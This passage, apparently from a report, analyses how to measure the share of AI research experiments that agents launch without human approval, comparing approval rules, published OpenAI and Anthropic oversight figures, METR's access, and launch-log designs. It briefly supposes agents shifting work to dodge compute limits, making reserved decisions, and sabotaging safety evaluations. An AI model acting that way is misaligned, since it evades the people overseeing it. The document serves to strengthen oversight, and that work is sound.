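Astra-class models initially had about a quarter of the GPUs. For every 1,000 GPUs in the initial total, the number allocated to Astra-class models fell from about 255 to 104, while the number allocated to other models rose from about 745 to 873. The total fell by only about 2%.

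The figures cover only some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. They also describe a single week, and the starting point was unusual because most of the Astra computing between 20 July and 6 August went to testing new security measures. Some of the drop may have come from those tests ending. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with researchers switching to other models, though some colleagues have also told it that they switched.

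Agents with a fixed budget could switch models even faster than the people at OpenAI did. If a company limited its agents to 1,000 GPU-hours a week on its main model and set no limit for smaller ones, the agents could move their experiments to the smaller models, and the number of unapproved runs might even rise. The limit could still be useful if the main model were the dangerous one. A company that also wants to limit how much research its agents do without approval needs a total limit that covers every model.

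## How the same month of work gives shares from 4% to 99%

This section applies each definition to the same invented month at an AI company to measure how much the unapproved share changes. Agents launch 2,100 runs, which belong to 128 studies and use 200,000 GPU-hours. People approve some of the work in each of the ways described so far and leave the rest unapproved.

| Work | Runs | Studies | GPU-hours per run | Total GPU-hours | Approval |
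|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 large training runs, each its own study | 20 | 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 | individual, one per run |
| 10 sweeps of 50 runs | 500 | 10 | 100 | 50,000 | batch, one per sweep |
| 30 small studies of 10 runs | 300 | 30 | 100 | 30,000 | one compute budget |
| 60 suites of 20 evaluations | 1,200 | 60 | 10 | 12,000 | one blanket approval |
| 8 other studies of 10 runs | 80 | 8 | 100 | 8,000 | none |
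| Total | 2,100 | 128 | | 200,000 | |

People launch no runs, so the share of all experiments equals the share of agent launches. If people had also launched 2,100 runs, every share counted by run would be half as large.

### One month under four rules

If only individual approvals count, people approved 20 of the 2,100 runs, so the unapproved share is 99.0%. Counting the batch approvals adds 500 approved runs and lowers the share to 75.2%. Counting the compute budget as approval adds another 300 runs, and counting the blanket approval adds another 1,200. That leaves 80 runs, or 3.8%, that nobody approved in any way.

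In the next table, each row also counts the approvals in the rows above it.

| Approvals that count | By run | By study | By GPU-hour | By run, without evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 99.0% | 76.6% | 50% | 97.8% |
| Batch | 75.2% | 76.6% | 25% | 42.2% |
| Compute budget | 61.0% | 53.1% | 10% | 8.9% |
| Blanket | 3.8% | 6.3% | 4% | 8.9% |

The "Batch" row applies the named-run rule, and the "Blanket" row applies the class rule. When counting by study, the first two rows are equal because approving a whole sweep already means approving one study individually.

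The order of the rules affects only the intermediate figures. Each rule removes the same number of runs in any order, but if the blanket approval came before the budget, the third figure by run would be 18.1% instead of 61.0%.

### Which choices matter most

A company that uses the named-run rule, counts runs and includes evaluations would publish 75.2%. Changing only the approval rule could move that figure as low as 3.8% or as high as 99.0%. Weighting by GPU-hours would lower it to 25%, and leaving out evaluations would lower it to 42.2%. Counting studies instead of runs would raise it only slightly, to 76.6%.

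That last result is a coincidence. The large runs and the sweeps make up about a quarter of both the runs (520 of 2,100) and the studies (30 of 128). The unapproved share of studies also depends on where one study ends and the next begins. If the company counted all of the month's evaluations as one study instead of 60, it would have 69 studies and an unapproved share of 56.5%.

Each study in this month has only one kind of approval, but real studies often mix different kinds. Suppose the agent adds five runs of its own after each sweep, much as it added runs at midnight in the duplicate-removal study. Under the named-run rule, the share of runs launched without approval rises only from 75.2% to 75.8%. The share of studies stays at 76.6% if approving the original plan is enough, but rises to 84.4% if people must have approved every run in a study. A company that counts studies has to state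 which definition of an approved study it uses.

Leaving out evaluations can raise or lower the share, depending on the approval rule. Under the named-run rule, evaluations count as unapproved, so removing them lowers the share from 75.2% to 42.2%. Under the class rule, they count as approved, so removing them raises the share from 3.8% to 8.9%. A company therefore can't call an exclusion cautious without naming its approval rule.

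The unit and the weight matter much less under the class rule, where every figure in the table is below 10%. This rule counts only the 80 unapproved runs, which are a small part of the month's work by any measure. But if agents had instead launched eight unapproved runs of 10,000 GPU-hours each, the share would be 0.4% by run and 29% by GPU-hour.

### Real clusters are even more uneven

In the invented month, the 20 large runs are 1% of the runs and use half of the computing. Real workloads can be more uneven. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes six months of jobs at Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2023. On Kalos, one of the lab's clusters, evaluations made up 92.9% of the jobs that used GPUs but only 0.8% of the GPU time. Pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, made up 3.2% of the jobs and used 94.0% of the time. An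 average pretraining job therefore used about 3,400 times as much GPU time as an average evaluation, while a large run in the invented month uses 500 times as much as an evaluation.

The data contains no approvals, so the shares below are for hypothetical approval policies. If people had approved every pretraining job and nothing else, the unapproved share would have been 96.8% by job and 6.0% by GPU time. If they had approved every evaluation and nothing else, it would have been 7.1% by job and 99.2% by GPU time. The second policy would look far stricter by job count, even though it would have left all pretraining unapproved.

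With only pretraining approved, leaving out evaluations would also lower the unapproved share of jobs on Kalos from 96.8% to about 55%, while the unapproved share of GPU time would stay near 5%.

*SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports a similar pattern on a cluster of 800 chips, where one project adapted large language models to medical work between December 2024 and March 2025. Jobs on a single eight-chip machine were 76.9% of all jobs but used 1.8% of the GPU time. Jobs on 17 or more machines were 3.3% of all jobs and used 73.3% of the time.

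The share also depends on how unfinished runs are counted. In their data, failed jobs were 16.9% of the total but used only 0.3% of the GPU time, since most crashed early. Cancelled jobs used 73.5%. Konishi and colleagues explain that researchers often set a very high number of training steps and stop the job once the model no longer improves. A company that left out failed jobs would hardly change its share by GPU-hour, but if it counted only jobs that ran to the end, it would leave out nearly three quarters of the computing, including many successful experiments.

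Both datasets are from before agents launched experiments in large numbers. Agents may make the pattern more extreme, because a small test now takes almost none of a person's time.

### Approvals and coverage

The tables follow from a short formula. Suppose people give $A$ approvals in a month, and the first covers $b_1$ experiments, the second $b_2$, and so on. If no experiment comes under two approvals, the number of approved experiments is the sum of these coverages, which is also $A$ times their mean, $b$. Dividing by the number of experiments counted, $N$, gives

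$$\text{approved share} = \frac{b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_A}{N} = \frac{A \times b}{N}$$

and the unapproved share is 1 minus this.

Under the class rule, the invented month has 32 approvals: 20 for large runs, ten for sweeps, one for a budget and one blanket approval. Together they cover 2,020 of the 2,100 runs, an average of about 63 per approval. The approved share is therefore 96.2%, which leaves the 3.8% shown in the table as unapproved.

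Twenty of the month's approvals cover one run each, ten cover 50 each, the budget covers 300 and the blanket approval covers 1,200. The mean is 63 runs per approval and the median is 1. A company that published only the median would suggest that people approve experiments one at a time, while publishing only the mean would hide that the blanket approval covers more than half of the runs. Without the blanket approval, the unapproved share would be 61.0%. The 20 single-run approvals together lower the share by only one percentage point.

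The same approvals are much closer in size when measured in GPU-hours. A large run uses 5,000 GPU-hours, and so does a sweep of 50 runs at 100 each. Thirty of the 32 approvals cover 5,000 GPU-hours apiece, and each lowers the share by 2.5 points. The budget covers 30,000 GPU-hours and the blanket approval covers 12,000. For this month, GPU-hours show better than run counts how much was at stake in each decision.

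The formula fails when approvals overlap. Suppose the compute budget's terms are loose enough to include 100 of the sweep runs that a researcher has already approved by name. Adding up the runs that each approval covers then gives 2,120 approved runs out of 2,100, or 101%. A company has to count each run once, under the most specific approval that covers it.

According to the formula, a company can lower its unapproved share by giving more approvals, by making each approval cover more, or by counting fewer experiments. Only the first requires people to make more decisions.

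### Why trends mislead

Suppose the next month is identical except that each sweep has 100 runs instead of 50. A researcher still approves each sweep once. The company now has 2,600 runs, of which people approved 1,020 by name, and its unapproved share under the named-run rule falls from 75.2% to 60.8%. People made the same 30 decisions as before, but a reader would probably conclude from the lower share that they had taken more control. The next table continues the calculation for larger sweeps, with every sweep run still using 100 GPU-hours.

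| Runs per sweep | Approvals | Mean coverage | Unapproved runs | Share by run | Share by GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 17 | 1,580 | 75.2% | 25% |
| 100 | 30 | 34 | 1,580 | 60.8% | 20% |
| 200 | 30 | 67 | 1,580 | 43.9% | 14% |
| 500 | 30 | 167 | 1,580 | 23.9% | 8% |

The lower share is accurate, because people did approve a larger fraction of the experiments. But the number of unapproved runs doesn't change, and neither does anyone's control over them. Publishing the number of unapproved runs next to the percentage would prevent most of the confusion.

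Counting by GPU-hour reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If the company doubled the number of runs in each sweep but made each run half as large, the share by GPU-hour would stay at 25%, while the share by run would still fall to 60.8%. Under the individual rule, doubling the runs in each sweep would instead raise the share by run from 99.0% to 99.2%.

The share can also stay the same while people make fewer decisions. Suppose they approve ten large runs instead of 20, and five sweeps of 102 runs instead of ten sweeps of 50. They have still approved 520 runs by name, so if the total remains 2,100, the unapproved share remains 75.2%, even though the number of human decisions has fallen from 30 to 15.

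A software change alone can alter the share. If an engineer rewrites the evaluation program so that each suite runs as one job instead of 20, the month's 1,200 evaluations become 60 runs. The total falls to 960 and the unapproved share under the named-run rule drops to 45.8%, though the agents test the same models on the same benchmarks.

The mix of work also changes during a project. In the medical project, jobs on 17 to 32 machines were common from mid-January to early March, while the team trained its main models on new data. Jobs on three to 16 machines became more frequent from mid-February, probably because the team had started adapting those models to specific tasks. If a company approves large runs individually and puts smaller ones under a budget, its unapproved share under the named-run rule would rise at that stage of every project, even if its policy stayed the same. New restrictions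 can have a similar effect, as when computing at OpenAI moved to other models within a week of the limits on Astra.

Statisticians face the same problem when they compare death rates between countries with older and younger populations. They calculate the rate for each age group, then combine the rates using one fixed age structure. A company could likewise calculate the unapproved share for each kind of work, then combine the shares using the mix of work from one fixed month. In the example with larger sweeps, the adjusted share would stay at 75.2%, because the share within each kind of work has not changed.

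The drawback of this adjustment is that the adjusted share might also stay the same if agents moved their work from approved sweeps to studies that nobody approves, and readers would want to know about that shift. The company should therefore publish both versions.

### Comparing two companies

Two companies that did this same month of work could publish 4% and 99% without either stating anything false. Two companies could also publish the same figure for very different work. A company that reports 25% might have people approving three quarters of its runs, or it might have done the work in this invented month and counted GPU-hours.

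A fair comparison between companies takes more than agreeing on the approval rule. Suppose a rival company makes 1,000 runs in the same month. People approve lists covering 900 evaluations of 10 GPU-hours each, and agents launch 100 training runs of 1,000 GPU-hours each under a compute budget. The next table compares this rival with the company in the invented month.

| Rule and weight | Invented month | Rival |
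|---|---|---|
| Named-run rule, by run | 75% | 10% |
| Named-run rule, by GPU-hour | 25% | 92% |
| Class rule, by run | 4% | 0% |
| Class rule, by GPU-hour | 4% | 0% |

The rival appears to have much more human approval by run, but much less by GPU-hour under the same rule. Under the class rule, it has no unapproved runs because its budget covers every training run. Readers can tell from the four rows together, but not from any single row, that people at the rival approve the small tests by name and leave the large experiments to the agents.

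If one company had the higher share in every row, it would rank higher under any of these rules or weights. The ranking could still depend on how each company divides its work into runs and on what its people do when they approve something. Chan and colleagues raise the second problem for a related measure, the rate of defects in AI-generated work that people have reviewed. One company may use "human review" to mean a quick glance and another to mean a detailed audit, which makes their defect rates hard to compare.

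Other measures of AI research also depend on the method of calculation. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. Even the low end of that range points to some acceleration, but an unapproved share between 4% and 99% supports no conclusion. A company therefore has to publish the separate figures, not just the range.

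### What computing misses

GPU-hours are the best simple weight because a few large runs still affect the share even when there are thousands of tiny tests. If the company's staff had forgotten to approve one of the 20 large runs in the invented month, the share under the class rule would have risen from 3.8% to only 3.9% by run, but from 4% to 6.5% by GPU-hour.

But a run that uses little compute can matter a great deal. One example is a short run of extra training on the company's most capable model. Another is an evaluation in the invented month that uses 10 GPU-hours, or 0.005% of the total. If that evaluation decides whether a new model is safe to use, a wrong result could do far more harm than a wasted training run. Pistillo and colleagues warn that if an agent sabotaged such a test, the company could put a model with unintended goals to work without enough safeguards.

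Nobody has a good way to turn such differences into weights. A company could count a safety evaluation as 1,000 ordinary runs, but the number would be arbitrary, and the company would have a reason to choose a convenient one. It is simpler to list separately the unapproved runs that involve the most capable model or the safety tests. In most months that list should be short enough for a person to read.

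GPU-hours also measure how long a job occupies its GPUs, not how much calculation they do. In the medical project, the median job on a single machine used its GPUs at 23.4% of capacity, compared with 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 machines. Many of the small jobs prepared data or ran evaluations, and spent much of their time waiting for other parts of the computer. Counting by GPU-hour therefore somewhat overstates small jobs' share of the calculation, but the error is usually minor because these jobs use so few of the total GPU-hours.

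A company-wide average can also hide a concentration of unapproved work, however the studies are weighted. Pistillo and colleagues make this point about measures of how much research AI leads, since people may still be slightly involved in most projects while AI already leads every task in one line of research. The eight unapproved studies in the invented month use 4% of the computing, but if they make up all the work in one line of research, agents have run that line for a month without a person approving any of it.

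## What AI companies publish now, and why it does not give the share

As of 5 December 2026, no AI developer is known to have published the share of its experiments that agents launch without human approval. Companies decide for themselves what to disclose about the agents in their research, and when. In November, Pistillo and colleagues called the available information incomplete at best and noted that each company uses its own metrics. The closest published figures are OpenAI's trend in the number of experiments and Anthropic's rating of how much of the work Claude leads, but neither shows whether a human approved the experiments.

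### Experiments per person at OpenAI

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per "active experimenter" had risen through the year and in August reached its highest level since the data begin in January 2025. OpenAI's notes on methods define "researcher" as any member of the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, but the company doesn't appear to have published a definition of "experiment". It could mean a scheduler job, a run or a whole sweep. At Meta, counting attempted jobs instead of completed runs more than tripled the total.

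OpenAI's figure is per "active experimenter", so it can rise even when the total number of experiments doesn't. Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 researchers run 8,000 experiments in one month, which is 20 per active experimenter and eight per researcher. The next month, half of the 400 hand their experiments over to the other half, whose agents can run them. The total is still 8,000, but there are now 40 experiments per active experimenter. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's figure as experiments "per researcher", which in this example would have stayed at eight.

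OpenAI notes that the rise is correlated with wider use of Codex, its coding agent, and that its computing capacity has also grown a lot since 2025. More chips would allow more experiments even if people launched every one by hand. The record is therefore weak evidence of how many experiments agents launch, and it contains no information about human approval.

OpenAI also measured how often people had to help an agent. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure excludes tasks that failed or whose outcome was uncertain.

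Interventions and approvals have to be counted separately. In the duplicate-removal study, the researcher approved a plan and then left the agent alone, so the task had an approval but no intervention. If the researcher had never seen a plan but had written at noon that the agent was using the wrong test set, the task would have had an intervention but no approved runs. Interventions could fall to zero as agents improve, even if people still approved every plan. OpenAI presents its intervention figure as a sign that agents still need steering on harder tasks, and it is good evidence for that.

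A third OpenAI measure sorts the tokens (words or pieces of words) that its coding agents write by type of work. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens, while code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and has grown since. Tokens measure how much an agent writes, so the small fraction for planning doesn't show that agents make few decisions. An agent might write 50,000 tokens of training code and then launch the run with a 50-token command. The launch would be about 0.1% of the output whether the run used one GPU-hour or 100,000.

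Agent-workdays, which rose from 3.1 per human workday in August to 5.7 in November, are an even less direct measure of the number of experiments. In an extreme example from Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. If all the agents worked the whole time, they did 110,000 agent-workdays, perhaps without training a single model.

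### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Readers could easily mistake Anthropic's best-known figure for the unapproved share because it is also a percentage. The company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) covered the figure on 17 September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

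"Leads" is one level on a scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. Economists often track automation with O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks, but its descriptions are too general for AI research. So Epoch AI listed more than sixty research tasks in six categories and rated how far current AI automates each one.

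| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | nothing useful | everything |
| 1, marginal | occasional lookups, ideas or polishing | the same work as before |
| 2, assists | speeds up parts of the task | drive the work and review all of it |
| 3, collaborates | large pieces, under close direction | make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4, leads | most of the task, from a broad request | supervise, correct and approve outputs |
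| 5, autonomous | the whole task | little or nothing |

OpenAI used Epoch AI's six categories to sort its tokens. Anthropic used the automation levels, and had Claude rate a sample of about 15,000 tasks. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error on 26% is small:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.26 \times 0.74}{15{,}000}} \approx 0.007$$

That is 0.7 percentage points. Mistakes in the ratings could matter much more. Epoch AI describes its own ratings on this scale as quite subjective, and at Anthropic, Claude was rating work it had taken part in. Anthropic puts more than 90% of its work at "collaborates" or above, so roughly two thirds must be at "collaborates". If Claude rated a tenth of the true "collaborates" tasks one level too high, that would add about seven points to the share of work it leads. A larger sample wouldn't correct such errors, but having people rate some of the same tasks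 would help detect them.

Even perfectly accurate ratings wouldn't give the unapproved share. At the "leads" level, a person approves outputs, which exist only after the experiments have run. The duplicate-removal study would probably count as "leads", since the agent did nearly everything from one request. Its unapproved share by run was 33%. That share would have been 0% if the researcher had approved all 36 runs in advance and 100% if the researcher had approved none, but the study would still count as "leads" in both cases.

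The unapproved share for a whole company could likewise be almost anything. Suppose agents lead 26 of 100 tasks. If people approve every run in all 100 tasks, the unapproved share is 0%. But suppose agents launch 100 runs without approval in each task they lead, while each of the other 74 tasks has two runs, both approved by people. The company then has 2,748 runs, of which 2,600, or 95%, have no approval. Agents could also launch unapproved runs in tasks where they only collaborate. The 26% of tasks that agents lead is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the unapproved share of runs.

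The rise from under 1% is more informative than the current level. It means people at Anthropic now hand over many more tasks with a broad request and look at the result when it is finished. Agents probably launch more experiments between the request and the finished result than they did in February, but we would need a record of the launches to know how many, and whether anyone approved them.

Epoch AI's task list doesn't separate launches either, at least in its main divisions. Its "Run" category consists of monitoring runs, keeping the hardware working and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI does suggest sorting a company's internal usage logs by purpose, and one of its examples is "deciding what experiment to run next". That would come closer to a count of launches, but it still wouldn't show whether a human approved them.

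### Blocked actions and reviewed transcripts

Anthropic's oversight figures look more like a record of approval, because they cover what the company stops and checks. In the same September publication, Anthropic reported that its systems had blocked about one in every 47,000 agent actions. An action may be as small as editing a file. If an agent takes 50 actions for each run it launches, that is one blocked action for about every 940 runs, and the blocked action usually won't be the launch.

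Counting every action that went ahead as approved would be wrong, because it would give an approved share of 99.998% based almost entirely on automated checks. A low blocking rate is also hard to interpret as a measure of safety, because agents may rarely attempt anything harmful or the checks may miss it.

Anthropic also uses AI monitors to read transcripts, the records of what agents did, after the work is finished. The monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Other AI systems filter and summarize these, and people review about 50, or one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts.

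The estimate by Pistillo and colleagues that people review about 0.0001% of agent activity or less starts from these numbers. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but it says that the monitors flag one or two in every thousand. Dividing the weekly flags by that rate gives the total:

$$\frac{100{,}000}{0.002} = 50\text{ million} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{100{,}000}{0.001} = 100\text{ million}$$

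Fifty reviews out of 50 million transcripts is 0.0001%, and 50 out of 100 million is 0.00005%. These percentages are correct if the two Anthropic documents behind them describe the same monitors over a similar period, but they cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Elsewhere in their paper, Pistillo and colleagues use a more cautious limit of 0.01%, which allows for inputs that are wrong by a factor of 100.

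The calculation counts transcripts, which is narrower than "activity". With about 30,000 research and engineering agents at work at any one time, 50 to 100 million transcripts a week would mean each agent finishes one every three to six minutes. Other kinds of agents may produce many of the transcripts, but most transcripts are probably short. The duplicate-removal study could have generated dozens of them, so a share of transcripts can't be converted into a share of experiments.

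The estimate also covers only dedicated safety review. A researcher who reads an agent's results and asks for a better chart has reviewed its work in the ordinary sense, but isn't counted among the 50. The 0.0001% figure fairly describes how rarely Anthropic's safety reviewers look at a transcript on that platform, but it is a poor measure of how much of the agents' work anyone reads.

Pistillo and colleagues calculate a higher rate for OpenAI, whose reports imply that 0.001% to 0.01% of internal coding sessions went on to further review. Taken literally, that is 10 to 200 times Anthropic's rate. The difference may come from definitions, since a person may not read every session that the monitoring system escalates, and the two companies may divide agents' work into records differently.

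These reviews come too late to be approvals, whatever their rate. Anthropic says they almost always happen within a week of the transcript, or within a few days when a model is newly deployed, but a 24-GPU-hour training run on eight chips finishes in three hours. If people approved every run before launch and safety reviewers still read 50 transcripts a week, the unapproved share would fall to zero, but the review rate would stay at 0.0001%.

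Pistillo and colleagues conclude from public sources that people still make consequential decisions about whether to go ahead, such as whether to approve a costly pretraining run. Chief scientists, chief executives or safety committees often make these decisions. In the invented month, people approved only the 20 largest runs, which left 99% of runs but only 50% of the computing unapproved. Real companies may have a similar gap between the two shares, but no company is known to publish how many runs its senior staff approve.

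### What METR could check

An outside evaluator with access to internal records could in principle fill the gap. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including data on headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access "unprecedented". The access included metrics on each stage of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work.

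METR used this access to study the pace of progress. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Globaia, which summarizes the findings, adds that the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. This suggests that agents don't run Anthropic's research unaided, but they may still launch many small experiments, because an agent helping a researcher can start a thousand runs.

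Access to private documents let METR test one of Anthropic's public statements. In a public report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. A company that said "people approve most of our experiments" could leave out just as much information, and only someone with access to its records would notice.

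METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and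 couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

METR is not publicly known to have examined a log of launches or approvals, though it may have seen one, since the published lists of what it examined are incomplete. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks in its research. Waiting for a person's approval could be such a bottleneck, but outsiders can't tell whether METR looked at it. The assessment also lacked its planned check on safety computing. It therefore neither confirms nor contradicts any particular figure for the share of experiments launched without approval.

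Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them the kind of access its internal risk teams have. They would monitor measures such as the share of work that Claude leads. This would help establish whether the 26% figure is accurate, but even an accurate figure wouldn't count human approvals. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run, and the redactions support that doubt. But Anthropic has already given METR access without any law requiring it to.

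### The published figures side by side

The table includes METR's estimate because it is the main independent figure, although it measures results instead of agents' actions.

| Figure | Unit | Numerator | Treatment of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: experiments per active experimenter, record in August | experiment, with no known definition | all experiments, whoever launched them | not recorded |
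| OpenAI: over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks needed intervention | task given to a coding agent | successful tasks with at least one intervention | counts human help, which may come after launch |
| OpenAI: 3.1, later 5.7, agent-workdays per human workday | eight hours of work | total agent hours divided by eight | not recorded |
| Anthropic: Claude leads 26% of research and development work | task, rated by Claude | tasks rated "leads" | a person approves outputs; approval before launch is unknown |
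| Anthropic: 1 in 47,000 actions blocked | agent action | blocked actions | an unblocked action needs no human decision |
| Anthropic: about 100,000 transcripts flagged a week | transcript | transcripts flagged by AI monitors | none; monitoring follows the work |
| Pistillo and colleagues: people review 0.0001% or less | transcript | about 50 human safety reviews a week | none; review follows the work |
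| METR: models improving about twice as fast | rate of improvement on well-specified tasks | recent rate, divided by the earlier rate | not measured |

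## How a developer could record and report the count

A developer could calculate every version of the unapproved share from a log with one line per run and a register of approvals. The cluster scheduler should write each line when the run launches, because an agent that kept its own log could omit runs or describe them wrongly.

### The launch record

The table shows the lines for two training runs in the duplicate-removal study. The researcher approved run 7 as part of the plan, and the agent added run 25 at midnight. The last column shows where the same information is usually found today.

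| Field | Run 7 | Run 25 | Usual source today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study and sweep | duplicates, sweep 1 | duplicates, sweep 2 | experiment tracker, if someone labeled the run |
| Parent run, if a fork | none | none | experiment tracker |
| Kind of run | training | training | configuration file |
| Launched by | agent A | agent A | often missing; the scheduler has an account name |
| Who started agent A | the researcher | the researcher | logs of the agent software |
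| Approval | B-31 | none | often missing |
| Launch time | Monday 14:05 | Tuesday 00:10 | scheduler |
| GPU-hours used | 24 | 24 | scheduler |

"B-31" refers to an entry in the register. The entry lists the type of approval (here a batch), the approver's login, the time of the decision, the scope and a saved copy of what the approver saw. For a batch, the scope is the list of runs. For a blanket approval, it is a description with an expiry date and a maximum number of runs. The entry for a compute budget also includes the number of GPU-hours left, a figure the scheduler updates at each launch.

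An agent might change a configuration or a dataset after the approval. To catch this, the register and the log can both store a fingerprint of each file, which is a short code that changes if the contents change. Two yes-or-no fields could also record whether the run involves the company's most capable model and whether it is a safety test, so that the company could find its small but risky runs with a single search.

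Large developers probably have most of this information already. Chan and colleagues expect them to track their computing use closely to control costs. Sorting it by purpose is harder, but a classifier could do this by tagging each job on the cluster. Slurm's accounting records include each job's number, account, and start and end times, but an administrator has to turn on GPU tracking. MLflow and W&B let users add their own labels to a run, which could record the study and the agent's name.

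Giving each agent its own account would show which agent launched a run. Recording approvals takes more work, because the scheduler has to look up the approval in the register, check that the run is within the approval's scope, and write "none" if it isn't. The scheduler doesn't have to block a run without approval, so a company that lets agents launch small experiments without asking can keep doing so and still have an accurate count.

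### From the log to the share

Give each run $i$ a weight $w_i$, which is either 1 or the GPU-hours it used. Let $U$ be the set of runs that agents launched without an approval of a type the rule accepts. Then

$$\text{unapproved share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in U} w_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

The named-run rule accepts individual and batch approvals. In the duplicate-removal study, that leaves 12 of the 36 runs (33%) in $U$. Those runs used 156 of the 468 GPU-hours, also 33%. Counting studies instead requires grouping the lines by study and deciding whether one unapproved run makes the whole study unapproved.

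The company can keep the log private and publish one line for each type of approval. For the invented month, the published table would look like this:

| Type of approval | Approvals | Runs | Runs per approval | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 20 | 20 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Batch | 10 | 500 | 50 | 50,000 |
| Compute budget | 1 | 300 | 300 | 30,000 |
| Blanket | 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
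| None | 0 | 80 | – | 8,000 |

Readers can use these five lines to calculate the share by run or by GPU-hour under any of the rules. They can also see why a share has changed. For example, if the named-run share fell only because every sweep doubled in size, the table would still show ten batch approvals, each now covering 100 runs instead of 50. A fuller version would separate training runs from evaluations, add the runs that people launched, and show how many of the unapproved runs an automated reviewer allowed.

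### Permission lists, surveys and computing by activity

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and recommend combining them, because none tracks automation perfectly. Three of them bear on unapproved experiments.

A permission list shows actions such as starting a training run or deploying a model, the human approval each needs by default, and any notable exceptions. Chan and colleagues think this list is fairly easy to produce because a company that uses agents has to decide on permissions anyway. They warn that formal permissions may differ from actual ones, because managers may grant exceptions easily or approve actions without much thought.

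A launch log can measure part of that difference. Suppose the list requires individual approval for every run above 1,000 GPU-hours, and the log contains 40 such runs, three of them without approval. The company has broken its own rule in 7.5% of cases. The log can't show how much thought went into the other 37 approvals.

Another metric is a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as launching training runs or dividing compute between teams. Researchers would report whether AI had generated the options, drafted the memo or made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes. They would also rate how crucial the AI's role was and describe what oversight it had. A company could add these questions to the sign-off form for large runs. The answers would add information that a launch log lacks. In the invented month, all 20 large runs have individual approval, but agents may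 have proposed all of them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the answers would be subjective and that researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

The third metric divides a company's computing among pretraining, later stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and service to customers. If internal inference grew much faster than service to customers, agents would probably be doing more of the research. Nobody has to define an "experiment" to use this metric, but it doesn't record who launched or approved anything.

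### Reserved decisions and planted flaws

Pistillo and colleagues focus on decisions that, if wrong, would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects. They want each company to list the decisions it reserves for people, such as approving a costly pretraining run, scaling up experiments, choosing a saved model as the basis for further development, and weakening oversight of agents. They suggest that the government draw up a common list, because existing lists of research tasks weren't designed to identify safety-critical decisions. Epoch AI's list, for example, covers which experiment to run next but not whether to relax monitoring of agents.

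Companies would also describe every case in which an agent made a reserved decision, whether by accident or on purpose. For rare events, a description is much more useful than a percentage. If an agent launched one reserved training run in a month with 2,100 runs, the share of runs launched without approval would rise by only 0.05 percentage points.

Pistillo and colleagues' other measure tests the approvers. The company slips deliberately flawed proposals in among the real ones and reports how many the approvers override. US airport security does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator already knows. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind on the people at AI companies who review what AI monitors flag. They caution that such tests probably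 overstate real-world detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

Small samples are another difficulty. A company that makes 20 large runs a month can't plant many flawed proposals before its approvers start to expect them. If it planted five and people overrode four, the measured rate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 28% to 99%. If people overrode 48 of 60 over a year, the range would narrow to roughly 70% to 90%.

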